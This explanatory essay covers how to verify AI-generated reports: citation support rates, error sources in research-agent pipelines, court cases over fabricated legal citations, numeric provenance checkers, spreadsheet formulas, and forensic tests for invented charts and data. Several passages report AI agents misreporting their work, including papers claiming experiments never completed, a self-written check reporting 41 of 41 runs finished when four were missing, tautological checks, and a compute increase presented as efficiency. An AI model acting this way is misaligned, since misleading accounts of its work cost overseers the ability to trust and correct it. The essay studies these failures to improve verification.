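The method probably makes the models look worse than they are. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation. This suits a paragraph that summarizes one article, but it also counts the model's own remarks as claims about the article. A model that cites once per paragraph could score worse than one that cites every sentence, even if both used their sources equally well. The program also tests each citation separately, which penalizes claims that depend on two sources. A claim fails if the page contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves the judge uncertain, so a failed claim isn't necessarily false.

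The judge makes mistakes of its own. If *s* is the true share of supported claims, *d* the judge's detection rate for unsupported claims and *f* its false positive rate, the measured share is

*s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*).

With made-up values of 80% for *s*, 90% for *d* and 20% for *f*, a report in which 80% of claims are supported would score only 66%. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report either of its error rates. For the topic test, they gave the judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly two printed pages. They don't mention a limit for the support test, but if there was one, the judge would have counted any support past it as missing.

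The paper describes 130 questions, but its results may come from only 30. For each of fourteen models, it reports a success rate, which is the share of questions that produced a cited report. Five of these rates are impossible with 130 questions. For example, no whole number out of 130 gives 83.3%, but 25 out of 30 does. All fourteen rates are possible with 30 questions.

DeepResearch Bench (Du and colleagues, 2025), one of the two collections the questions came from, reported much higher figures: between about 78% and 90% of the citations from four commercial deep research agents supported their claims. Its rules were more generous. A language model first picked out the statements that went with each link, so a sentence without its own citation was not automatically given another sentence's. The judge then accepted a statement if the page contained all *or part* of it, and set aside pages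 with no readable content. Because a partial match was enough, both halves of the shared claim in the bicycle memo would be accepted. The two studies also tested different systems, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

All fourteen models did much better at giving working links and on-topic sources than at citing sources that support their claims, so that pattern is more reliable than any single percentage. The percentages are also dated, because all three companies have since released newer models.

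Legal research tools that retrieve real decisions before they answer have a similar weakness. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates of 17% to 33% for such tools from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. That study counted an answer as an error if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. These rates are per answer, so they can't be compared directly with the rates per claim above. The tools have also changed since the tests.

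### Where a research agent introduces the error

A deep research agent is often several models working in sequence. In the systems Hirsch and colleagues studied, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A mistake at any stage can pass into the next, with a citation that makes it look reliable.

Hirsch and colleagues traced these mistakes by comparing each stage's output only with the material that stage had received. For a given sentence, an LLM judge copies out every passage in the input that supports it, and a program confirms that the copied passages really appear there. Further tests then sort any error into one of four types:

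- The input does not fully support the sentence, which the researchers call a hallucination.
- The input supports the sentence, but the necessary part of the input had no citation.
- The input had citations, but the sentence has none.
- The sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs.

Stages that summarized one page at a time made few errors. In the MS-Agent system, only 0.9% of sentences in single-page summaries contained an error. AI-Q's searcher summarized all the pages from a search together, and 62.0% of its sentences contained errors. The two searchers ran on different models, so the number of pages may not be the only cause of the difference. In a third system, TrajectoryKit, a weaker model made errors in 14.9% of sentences even when summarizing single pages.

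The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports. It made fewer errors per sentence than the researcher stage, but its sentences reach the reader, while much of what the earlier stages write does not. About 31% of the errors in the finished reports were hallucinations, and the rest were problems with citations. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes, which a reader cannot open. TrajectoryKit's failures were more serious, with hallucinations making up 95% of its errors. Its orchestrator often attributed an invented statistic to a real source.

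How to correct an error depends on where it occurs. Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two changes to AI-Q's orchestrator: instructing it not to use information without a citation, and giving it extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. Each change raised recall from 64.5% to about 70%, a gain only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty. Precision rose to 91.0% with the instruction and 94.1% with the extracts.

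The judge was imperfect here too. On 50 sentences, it chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time, though some of the disagreements may be only about the type of error. The method also skips tables, where a research report may put many of its numbers.

Someone checking a finished report should open the original pages rather than rely on the agent's notes. The report may match the notes because the agent copied an error from them.

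### The brief that lost its quotation marks

Lexis, Westlaw's main competitor, is introducing warnings that distinguish four kinds of false citation, according to UNC Law Library. Two of them are an invented quotation from a real case and an invented ruling attributed to a real case. Checking that the case exists would catch neither, and searching its text would catch only the invented quotation.

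Correcting a fabricated quotation can leave the false claim in place, as happened in a Delaware dispute over legal fees. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a letter from the judge to the lawyers, describes the events. The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged that he had used an AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements.

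For instance, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company usually have financial interests in line with the company's. *Perconti* is a real case about using corporate funds for personal benefit, but the judge found that it doesn't contain this idea. A text search would have shown in seconds that the original quotation wasn't in the decision. Once the quotation marks were gone, someone had to read the decision to find the error. The lawyer nevertheless insisted that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments.

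In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. He did not verify the authorities himself, before or after their review.

### Witnesses who never testified

*ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a New Mexico case in which the defense lawyer, Stephen Aarons, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials. He told the state's supreme court that he had expected "a bulletproof summary". The resulting brief included testimony from people who did not exist. The source in this case was the trial record, which no index of published work covers.

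Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the court's order lists four invented witnesses, two of them police officers. The order also lists three people to whom the brief attributed false testimony, including a man who supposedly testified that the defendant had threatened him. The brief also misrepresented two real decisions of the same court.

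These errors take different amounts of work to find. Searching the transcript for the names of the four invented witnesses would show that they never testified. The other three did testify, so someone would have to read their testimony and compare it with the brief. Because the transcript was computer-generated, they might also need to check an important passage against the official record or a recording.

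Aarons did none of this. He told the New Mexico Supreme Court, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings" (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*). In September 2026 the court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board.

### Clinical summaries and the patient's record

The evidence for a hospital discharge summary, like that for the New Mexico brief, is in one private collection of documents. That collection may contain hundreds of notes, and a doctor who had to reread them all to check the summary would save little time by having a model write it.

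VeriFact, a system that Chung and colleagues published in 2025, automates the comparison. It splits the summary into simple statements and searches the patient's notes for passages relevant to each one. An LLM judge then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. The researchers compared these labels with those of clinicians who had done the same task. VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%.

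The comparison somewhat favors VeriFact, because a combined verdict contains fewer random mistakes than one person's labels and is therefore easier to agree with. Overall agreement is also a poor measure of the detection rate. If 90% of the statements in a summary were supported, a program that labeled every statement as supported would agree with a perfect reviewer 90% of the time and catch no errors.

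Checking whether the source supports each statement in a summary also cannot reveal what the summary leaves out. If the notes record an allergy to penicillin and the summary never mentions it, every statement in the summary can still pass. To find the omission, a reviewer has to work from the notes to the summary, with a list of things that every summary should contain.

### When the source itself is wrong

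Patient records contain mistakes, and a summary that repeats one will pass a check of whether the record supports it. The same can happen with sources that readers have good reason to trust.

In June 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the case's invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as an example. The copy was watermarked with an instruction not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both initially imported its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. Within a few days, the companies replaced the text with an image. Until then, a lawyer who looked up *Varghese* could have found it in a professional database, and any quotation copied from it would have matched word for word.

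The Georgia order had more authority than a stray database entry because a trial judge had issued it. Its false citations apparently came from a draft by the prosecutor. She later apologized for the errors, and Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* reports that the justices sanctioned her and sent the appeal back to the trial court. Before the justices acted, a brief could have described, quoted and cited the order accurately, and a reader could have discovered that the order's reasoning had no basis only by looking up the cases it cited.

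## Tracing a number to the work that produced it

Many numbers in a document have no source to look up because the model calculated them from a data file. To check such a number, someone has to establish its provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it.

### The chain behind the growth figure

Suppose the bicycle shops' model worked out the 34% growth in Belgian sales instead of finding it in a publication. The provenance of that figure would be a chain like this one:

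1. A trade association's raw file lists bicycle sales by country, year and type.
2. A filter keeps only electric cargo bikes in Belgium, which leaves sales of 12,400 in 2024 and 16,592 in 2025.
3. A formula gives the growth rate: (16,592 − 12,400) / 12,400 = 0.33806.
4. Rounding turns 0.33806 into 34%.
5. A sentence in the memo states that Belgian sales grew 34% in 2025.

An error can enter at any step. If the filter keeps the Dutch rows by mistake, the remaining steps will still run, and the finished sentence will contain a believable percentage.

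*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, is a common model for such records. It describes provenance with three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as the raw file, the filtered table or the memo. An activity, such as filtering or calculating, uses entities and produces new ones. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity; here the agents are the language model and the employee who gave it the task. Signed origin records for images use a similar idea.

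The links in a PROV record point backward in time, the same direction a checker works. In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the record from the chart to a table of figures grouped by region, and from there to a government data set. The record also names the person who made the table and the chart. With access to the files, she could compare the figures at each step and find where the error entered.

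### Live formulas and pasted values

A spreadsheet can contain part of this chain. If cells B2 and B3 hold the sales for 2024 and 2025, cell B4 can calculate the growth rate with the formula =(B3-B2)/B2. A reader who clicks on B4 sees the formula, and Excel can draw arrows to B4 from the cells the formula uses. If the association corrects its 2024 figure, updating B2 also updates the growth rate. A cell that holds only the pasted value 0.338 looks the same on the page, but it doesn't show where the value came from and won't change when the sales figures do.

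*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on building complete financial spreadsheets. For one task, a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web version filled the output columns with correct values it had calculated elsewhere instead of formulas. Comparing the values with the expected answers would not have revealed this, but the LLM judge flagged the missing formulas and called the result "unauditable". Experts who inspected the spreadsheets found that agents built into Excel also tended to paste values, although the paper doesn't report how often.

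Checking the formulas can also reveal errors that don't affect the current answer. In another spreadsheet, a formula added up the wrong set of quarters, but the quarterly figures were so close together that the total matched the expected value. The formula would give the wrong total as soon as someone entered different figures.

A live formula is of limited use if nobody can follow it. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of 101 tasks, found that agents wrote long, nested formulas on the harder tasks. Spreadsheets made with the Excel add-ins also often lacked sources for their assumptions. Passing a task required correct answers and few violations of the other quality criteria, and the best agent passed only 16% of them. Splitting a long formula into labeled steps makes it easier to check, because a reader can recompute each step separately.

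### Presence and provenance

A script can search the model's files for each number in the document, but a match shows only that the value occurs somewhere in them. Checking provenance also requires confirming that the value comes from the experiment, quantity or period that the sentence names. A search for 34% would succeed even if the only match were Dutch growth in 2022 and the sentence were about something else. The document would then contain a misattributed number, which is a real value reported for the wrong experiment, quantity, period or run.

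The best evidence on such numbers comes from scientific papers written by AI agents, because researchers have released the agents' files along with the papers. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems, proposed mostly by scientists from US national laboratories. For each problem, the agent had to run experiments and submit a paper with its code and logs. An LLM judge then compared the submissions with written criteria.

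Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 of them, numbers in the paper that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. The 21 that passed came from three agents, GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). Failing one criterion meant failing the whole check. If submissions had needed to meet only 90% of the criteria, 31 would have passed. Pass rates also depend on the judge, and a second judge passed more papers in a sample of 30.

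A failed check doesn't show whether an agent invented a result or reported a real one in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) therefore breaks down all 540 judgments, four for each submission, by criterion. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether its numbers could be traced, but only 1% of those on results typed directly into the code instead of computed. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten repeated runs where the agent had done nine.

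### Real values in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, comparing each with the agent's files:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Supported by the result the paper describes | 158 |
| In the files, but only for something else | 47 |
| No supporting entry in the files | 6 |
| Not a result, such as a setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files but were attributed to the wrong source. The researchers had deliberately sampled some kinds of numbers more heavily than others. After adjusting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values attributed to the wrong source. One paper reported the standard deviation from a different run as its method's error. Another reported a baseline's score as its own method's score. The other six numbers had no supporting entry in the files, but they were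 not necessarily invented. An agent may have taken them from earlier literature or calculated them without saving the result.

The four-in-five figure is weaker evidence of copying mistakes than it appears, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one could easily match something by chance. When the researchers slightly altered the last digits of reported numbers, about 88% of the altered values also matched an entry somewhere in the files. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which could be a coincidence. The misplaced standard deviation does look like a copying mistake.

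Searching the files for a number is a poor way to check it. The search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another. These rates were almost bound to be high, because most of the unsupported numbers were in the files by definition.

### How the provenance checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that uses fixed rules and no language model. It works in five steps.

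1. It extracts each number from the paper with the words around it. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column heading and caption. It skips whole numbers and numbers with only one significant digit, because most of them are counts or match too many entries.
2. It finds candidate entries in the result files, meaning values that round to the reported number. It ignores the agent's own prose and code, as well as bulk data.
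3. It scores how well the words attached to each candidate match the words around the number in the paper.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number if the best candidate scores at least 0.12 and beats every decoy. A person has to check the rest.

If *C* is the set of words around the number and *E* is the set attached to the candidate, the score is

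|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|),

where the vertical bars count the words in a set. The score rises with the number of shared words and falls if the candidate has many words that don't appear in the paper.

A simplified version of the bicycle memo shows why the decoys matter. Suppose the words around 34% are "Belgium", "cargo", "bike", "sales", "growth" and "2025". A candidate labeled "Belgium sales growth 2025" shares four of them and scores 4/√(6 × 6), or 0.67. If the only 34% in the files is instead labeled "Netherlands sales growth 2022", it shares two words and scores 2/√(8 × 6), or 0.29, which is still above the threshold.

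One of the decoys is 28%. Suppose that was Belgian growth in 2023. Its label then shares three words with the memo and scores 0.46. This decoy is known to be wrong but fits the sentence better than the reported 34%, so the checker does not certify the 34%. If none of the decoys had matched anything, the checker would have certified the Dutch figure.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers that were results. The human annotators had labeled 78 of those 85 as supported, so the checker's precision was 92%. The researchers fixed the rules for certification before anyone labeled the numbers, and precision was similar on papers they set aside for a final test, at 27 of 29. The checker would certify only about 23% of all the results in these papers. That share is smaller than 85 of 211 because the sample included extra certified numbers.

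Of the 126 results the checker did not certify, the annotators had labeled 80 as supported, so treating "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong 63% of the time. It would have given the checker a detection rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 51%.

The checker missed supported numbers in sentences that reported several results, because the words describing one number weakened the match for another. In a large table of similar results, a wrong value could fit as well as the correct one. Sometimes an unrelated line in a log scored higher than the right entry. A person can often resolve these cases by opening the file.

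Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the submissions. On average, it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% of the numbers from each of the other seven agents. The researchers attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers were, not to how easily the checker could read the files. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the checker normally finds only about a third of supported numbers, because it must have found far more than that for GPT-6 Astra. Clearer labels in the files could explain part of the gap.

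Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the LLM judge, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge had two or three criteria per submission for tracing numbers, so it examined only a few headline results. The researchers suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 may report those correctly while many of its other numbers are harder to trace, though they haven't confirmed this. Someone who checks only the figures in a report's summary could get a similarly favorable impression.

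### An LLM with the same evidence

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the material that the annotators had used: the labeling guide, the text around each number and the three best candidates from the files. These are the results for all 211 numbers:

| Check | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears in the files | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 |
| Rule-based checker | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |
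| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 of 158 | 19 of 53 |

The model accepted nearly all the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Because it accepted so many more numbers overall than the checker did, its acceptances were almost as reliable, with about 89% of them correct against the checker's 92%. It leaves far less for a person to review but lets more errors through.

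The two methods work better together. Both accepted 52 of the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, and 51 of the 52 were supported. Of the numbers that only the model accepted, 80% were supported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend certifying as many numbers as possible with the rule-based checker, then using the model to sort the rest for human review. The model isn't a fully independent check, because it was given only the candidates that the checker's search chose.

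These results come from one benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team. The method also needs result files that a program can read, and the reader of a business memo often has no files at all.

### Reports that carry their evidence

Even research systems often come without the records a checker needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the execution records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. A random seed is the starting value that makes a program repeat the same "random" choices.

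One remedy is to insert numbers into a report directly from the result files instead of retyping them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think this would remove most of the misattribution they found. In the bicycle memo, the 34% would link to cell B4 of the spreadsheet. The link could still point to the wrong cell, but a reader could follow it and see the mistake.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, want deep research agents to link every claim to its evidence and to the reasoning in between. Each link would record whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. They propose four measures for the result:

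- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim, which is close to citation precision.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

The third measure covers disagreement between sources, which a support check can miss. If one source puts Belgian growth at 34% and another at 19%, a memo that cites only the first can still pass the check.

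Rasheed and colleagues argue that a complete log of an agent's actions, which some developers consider sufficient, may not show which evidence supports which claim. They describe a paper in which The AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana AI, tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its method was more accurate but needed 23% more computation, and the paper still presented the result as improved efficiency. The logs recorded what had run but not why the system had counted higher accuracy as efficiency, and outside evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened.

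W3C makes a related point about its own model. A painter may mix some paint while making a picture but never apply it to the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the painting doesn't derive from it. Similarly, a log could show that the language model opened the trade association's file before writing the memo, even though the 34% came from a news article it opened a minute later.

Critics also object that detailed evidence links add cost and delay. Rasheed and colleagues reply that automated checks of the links take milliseconds per claim and that checking reports by hand can cost more than generating them. But if a model writes the links, it can attach a claim to the wrong evidence, just as it can attach a number to the wrong run. Someone still has to check that the evidence supports the claim, although the link gives them a place to start.

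### Traceable numbers from bad analyses

A fully traceable number can still be misleading. Suppose the trade association began including online shops in its sales figures in 2025. The file, filter, formula and rounding behind the 34% could all be correct, but part of the growth would come from counting more shops. Alfaqeeh and colleagues similarly warn that a number certified by their checker matches a recorded result, but the experiment behind that result may be flawed.

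Agents often make this kind of mistake in spreadsheets. Poeltl and colleagues found that 44% of failures to reach the correct answer came from misread instructions and 28% from poor professional judgment. For example, some agents paid employees their full monthly salary twice a month. In one spreadsheet, the share of customers using a product grew past 100%, which made the estimated market about fifty times too large. Live formulas would help a reader find these mistakes but wouldn't prevent them.

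Checks that agents build into their own work can have the same weakness. In one spreadsheet, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the previous five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. This check could not fail, because an average always lies within the range of the values it is calculated from.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar mistake by Claude Fable 5. It planned to test four methods at each of two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments were complete, but the program took its list of experiments from the incomplete schedule. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished. Comparing the results with the original plan would have shown that four runs were missing.

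## Checking graphs, images and data sets

The bicycle shops' memo includes a bar chart of Belgian sales from 2021 to 2025, which may have no real figures behind it. The right check depends on how the picture came about, and there are four common cases:

- A program draws the chart from real data. The model writes a short script that reads the trade association's file and plots the yearly totals.
- A program draws the chart from invented data. The script is nearly the same, but the model has typed five made-up numbers into it.
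- An image model, which turns a written description into a picture, paints the chart. There is no table of values behind it, so the bars, axis and labels may not agree with one another.
- Someone alters a photograph or scan, for instance by having an AI tool move or replace part of it.

Software that checks images for signs of AI may detect altered photographs and charts made by an image generator. It can't distinguish a plotted chart of real sales figures from one of invented figures, because plotting software draws both the same way.

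### Why invented graphs are harder to catch than invented references

The argument that graphs are the harder case has four premises:

1. No index of graphs exists, so a reader can't look one up as they would a title.
2. The picture hides the data.
3. A plausible shape is easy to produce.
4. That leaves the reader's expectation as the only test.

If all four were true, an invented graph would pass whenever it showed what the reader expected. Each is partly true.

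Databases of published images are good at finding copies. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates suspicious research images, uses two programs that compare the pictures in a paper with millions of published ones, according to Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026) describes images from a study of diabetic rats that also appeared in 23 unrelated papers. But a new image matches nothing in these databases, whether it is honest or invented, so a missing match is normal for a graph, although it is a warning sign for a journal article.

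A chart copied from a spreadsheet into a memo may still contain its table of values, which the reader can open. With a flat picture of the same chart, the reader can only measure the heights of the bars. Readers can learn even less from a chart of averages, because very different sets of answers can have the same average.

There is some direct evidence that plausible results are easy to produce. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write research papers with invented tables of results. They showed three doctoral students in computer science 25 of these tables and 25 real ones, without the surrounding papers. The students would rate an invented table as more suspicious than a real one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was very small and used only tables, but a bar chart usually shows less detail than a table, so it gives a reader less to question.

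The details are harder to get right than the general shape. The invented tables repeated values more often than real tables, and more of their columns rose or fell steadily. Painted figures often have faulty labels. *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) reports a small pilot on scientific diagrams in which the best of three systems scored 0.74 out of 1 for its text and 0.98 for each of the other qualities. Another system labeled the protein complex mTORC1 as "mTJRC1", an error that a biologist would notice but most other readers would not.

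In *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals* (2026), Nan Li, who studies how the public judges scientific images, writes that people without such knowledge ask whether an image looks technically sophisticated, whether it comes from a trusted institution and whether it fits what they already believe. AI makes it easy to produce images that look sophisticated, and images often lose their original source as they circulate online, so people fall back on their beliefs. For example, a shop owner who expects demand for cargo bikes to grow has little reason to question a chart with five rising bars.

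A reader who can measure the bars or ask for the data can check a chart against more than their own expectations. The argument is therefore most convincing for a new chart supplied as an image without its data, and much less convincing for a copied image or a chart with its table attached.

### Redrawing the chart from its data

The available checks, from strongest to weakest, are:

1. Obtain the data and the script, and redraw the chart.
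2. Read values off the chart and recompute totals, percentages and averages.
3. Compare the chart with the text and with an outside series of figures.
4. Examine the image file.

The reader can check the memo's chart by running the script that drew it on the association's file and comparing the result with the chart in the memo. If the script contains five typed numbers and never opens the file, the reader can see this in the code and ask where the numbers came from. If the model generated the chart directly as an image, there is no original script. The model may write one afterward if asked, so the reader has to run it and check that its chart matches the one in the memo.

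The script also shows choices that are easy to overlook in the picture, such as a missing year or an axis that doesn't start at zero. Sales rose by 34%, from 12,400 in 2024 to 16,592 in 2025, but on an axis that starts at 10,000, the bar for 2025 would be 2.7 times as tall as the bar for 2024.

Economists found problems of this kind in a study that predates ChatGPT. The *American Economic Review* published "Dividend Taxes and the Allocation of Capital", about a French tax increase, in 2022 and retracted it in 2023. Retraction Watch's *Econ study retracted after researchers find ‘undocumented alterations in the code’* (2023) reports that other researchers had found inconsistencies in the code, which they said drove the main findings. They could not have examined the code if they had only had a printed figure. One author stood by the results and replied that the flaws had no major effect. Times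 Higher Education's *Author contests own retraction note after ‘unintentional errors’* (2023) reports that the dispute also involved an error in how a figure was drawn.

### When the data are invented too

Requiring raw data exposes a chart that has no data behind it, but a model can invent the data too. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* describes tests in which GPT-4o produced records of surgical patients. When the researchers supplied summary statistics from a real data set, the invented records closely resembled it. Medical papers routinely publish such statistics, so a fabricator could easily obtain them.

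One forensic test checks the last digits of numbers for patterns that real data rarely contain. *Potential COVID-19 test fraud detection*, a study of claims by German test centers, explains that each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about 10% of the time. Too many zeros and fives suggest that someone rounded the numbers or made them up. The test needs a fair amount of data, and the researchers applied it only to centers that had billed for tests on at least 30 days.

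Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, ran a range of such tests on data that GPT-4o had invented for three fictional studies of eye treatments. The model produced 12 data sets, and 103 of 304 tests, or 33.9%, found signs of fabrication. Some of the flaws required no statistics:

- patients' names did not match their gender;
- first visits took place on weekends;
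- ages did not agree with dates of birth.

Other flaws appeared only in the numbers. Measurements that should rise and fall together were almost unrelated, some last digits came up too often, and some values had a suspicious distribution.

The researchers then built a custom version of the model with detailed instructions for avoiding these flaws. In 12 new data sets, only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found signs of fabrication, and four of the 12 passed the whole examination as authentic. The researchers describe the improvement as 29.3% fewer signs of fabrication, but that figure is the difference in percentage points, and the share of tests that found signs fell by 86%.

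But one of the researchers, Wjst, argues that a credible data set is much harder to generate than news coverage suggested. He makes this argument in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, a blog post about an earlier paper by members of the group. The first 12 data sets support him, since a careful reader would notice mismatched names in a patient list. The later 12 show that knowing the tests helps a fabricator a lot. Those 12 date from November 2024, and newer models are unlikely to be worse at following such instructions.

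Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a program that detects invented tables. The program uses a language model to compare how predictable a table's digits are with how predictable its headings and labels are. Invented tables tended to combine conventional labels with unusual numbers. The program also looks for the excessive regularity described above. When set to flag about 5% of real papers, it caught 93% of the papers invented by GPT-4o, but only 22% of those invented by GPT-5.2, whose papers were not in its training data. Huang and colleagues recommend using the program to choose papers to review by hand, and warn against treating its output as evidence of misconduct.

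Anyone who needs to rule out invented data therefore has to trace the data to whoever collected it. The bicycle shops could ask the trade association for the file instead of relying on a copy from the model. A hospital can compare some rows in a clinical data set with its patient records.

A recent dispute in economics shows why the evidence should come from someone else. In December 2026, the *American Economic Review* retracted Michela Giorcelli's 2019 article *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, about a training program for Italian managers after the Second World War. Cantoni (2026) writes in a comment on the article that he could not find the archival records on the participating firms and people. He also found no evidence for the claims that the program was limited to five provinces and allowed 1,275 managers to visit the United States.

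Giorcelli responded with images of documents from the 1950s. *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (Crosnoe, 2026) reports that the journal hired a font specialist, who found text from the digital era in nine of ten images. The specialist thought it "probable" that someone had replaced text in the tenth. The editor also found the original sources of two images, and neither matched what Giorcelli had supplied. Giorcelli contests the retraction. The journal's investigation began in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026), so the case took well over a year to resolve.

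The author's additional documents raised new questions about authenticity. The editor's search was a stronger check because it used sources the author did not control.

### Reading values off the chart

Often the reader has only the picture. Suppose the bars in the memo reach about 12,400 for 2024 and 15,500 for 2025, and that reading them by eye could be off by 250 in either direction. The lowest growth rate that fits the chart is

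15,250 / 12,650 − 1 = 21%,

and the highest is

15,750 / 12,150 − 1 = 30%.

The 34% in the text lies outside this range, so either the chart or the sentence is wrong. Similar arithmetic works for other charts. Pie chart slices should add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and monthly bars should add up to the yearly total.

These comparisons find only contradictions. If the model invented the growth rate and then drew bars to fit it, the chart and the text will agree. Data from an outside source can help catch this. If a government report put Belgian sales of *all* electric bicycles in 2025 at 15,000, the memo's figure of 16,592 for cargo bikes alone could not be right unless the two sources counted sales differently.

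### Averages that cannot occur

Some invented averages are arithmetically impossible. Suppose the memo states that 28 customers rated a test ride on a whole-number scale from 1 to 7, with a mean of 5.19. The mean is the total of the ratings divided by 28, and the total has to be a whole number. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146:

145 / 28 = 5.18

146 / 28 = 5.21

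*The GRIM Test* (Nicholas Brown and James Heathers, 2017) introduced a way to check whether a reported mean is possible. GRIM is short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. A mean *m* from *n* whole-number answers is possible only if *k*/*n* rounds to *m* for some whole number *k*. For example, 28 whole-number ratings cannot have a mean that rounds to 5.19.

The test is most useful for small groups. There are 100 two-decimal values from 5.00 to 5.99, and the mean of 28 answers can round to only 28 of them, so a value picked at random would fail the test 72% of the time. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal value is possible, so the test can't detect a wrong mean.

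The test also works on percentages, according to the documentation for scrutiny, a software package that runs it. If the memo states that 35% of 30 customers would buy a cargo bike, the percentage or the number of customers is wrong, because 10 customers would be 33% and 11 would be 37%.

A mean can fail the test and still be correct. If one of the 28 customers left the question blank, the mean comes from 27 ratings, and 140 / 27 rounds to 5.19. The test also doesn't apply to measurements that can take any value, such as weight. If each rating is an average of four questions, the mean comes from 112 answers, so every two-decimal mean is possible.

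Brown and Heathers applied the test to psychology articles in leading journals. They could use it on 71 of 260 articles, of which 36 contained at least one mean that appeared impossible and 16 contained several. The researchers asked for the data behind 21 articles and received them for nine. All nine had at least one reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections. The test was therefore good at finding mistakes in this group, but a reporting error does not show that anyone invented the data.

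Statcheck is a program that checks whether the numbers reported for a statistical test are consistent with each other. A psychology article might report "*t*(40) = 2.20, *p* = .01", where *p* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third, so statcheck can recalculate it. For the usual two-sided test, *p* should be .034, so the program would flag the reported value.

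GRIM and statcheck are quick and can be run without the data. But if a model invents 28 ratings and then runs code to average them, the mean will be a possible one, and GRIM won't flag it. The two checks are more likely to catch a model that writes the summary figures without calculating them.

### What image detectors catch

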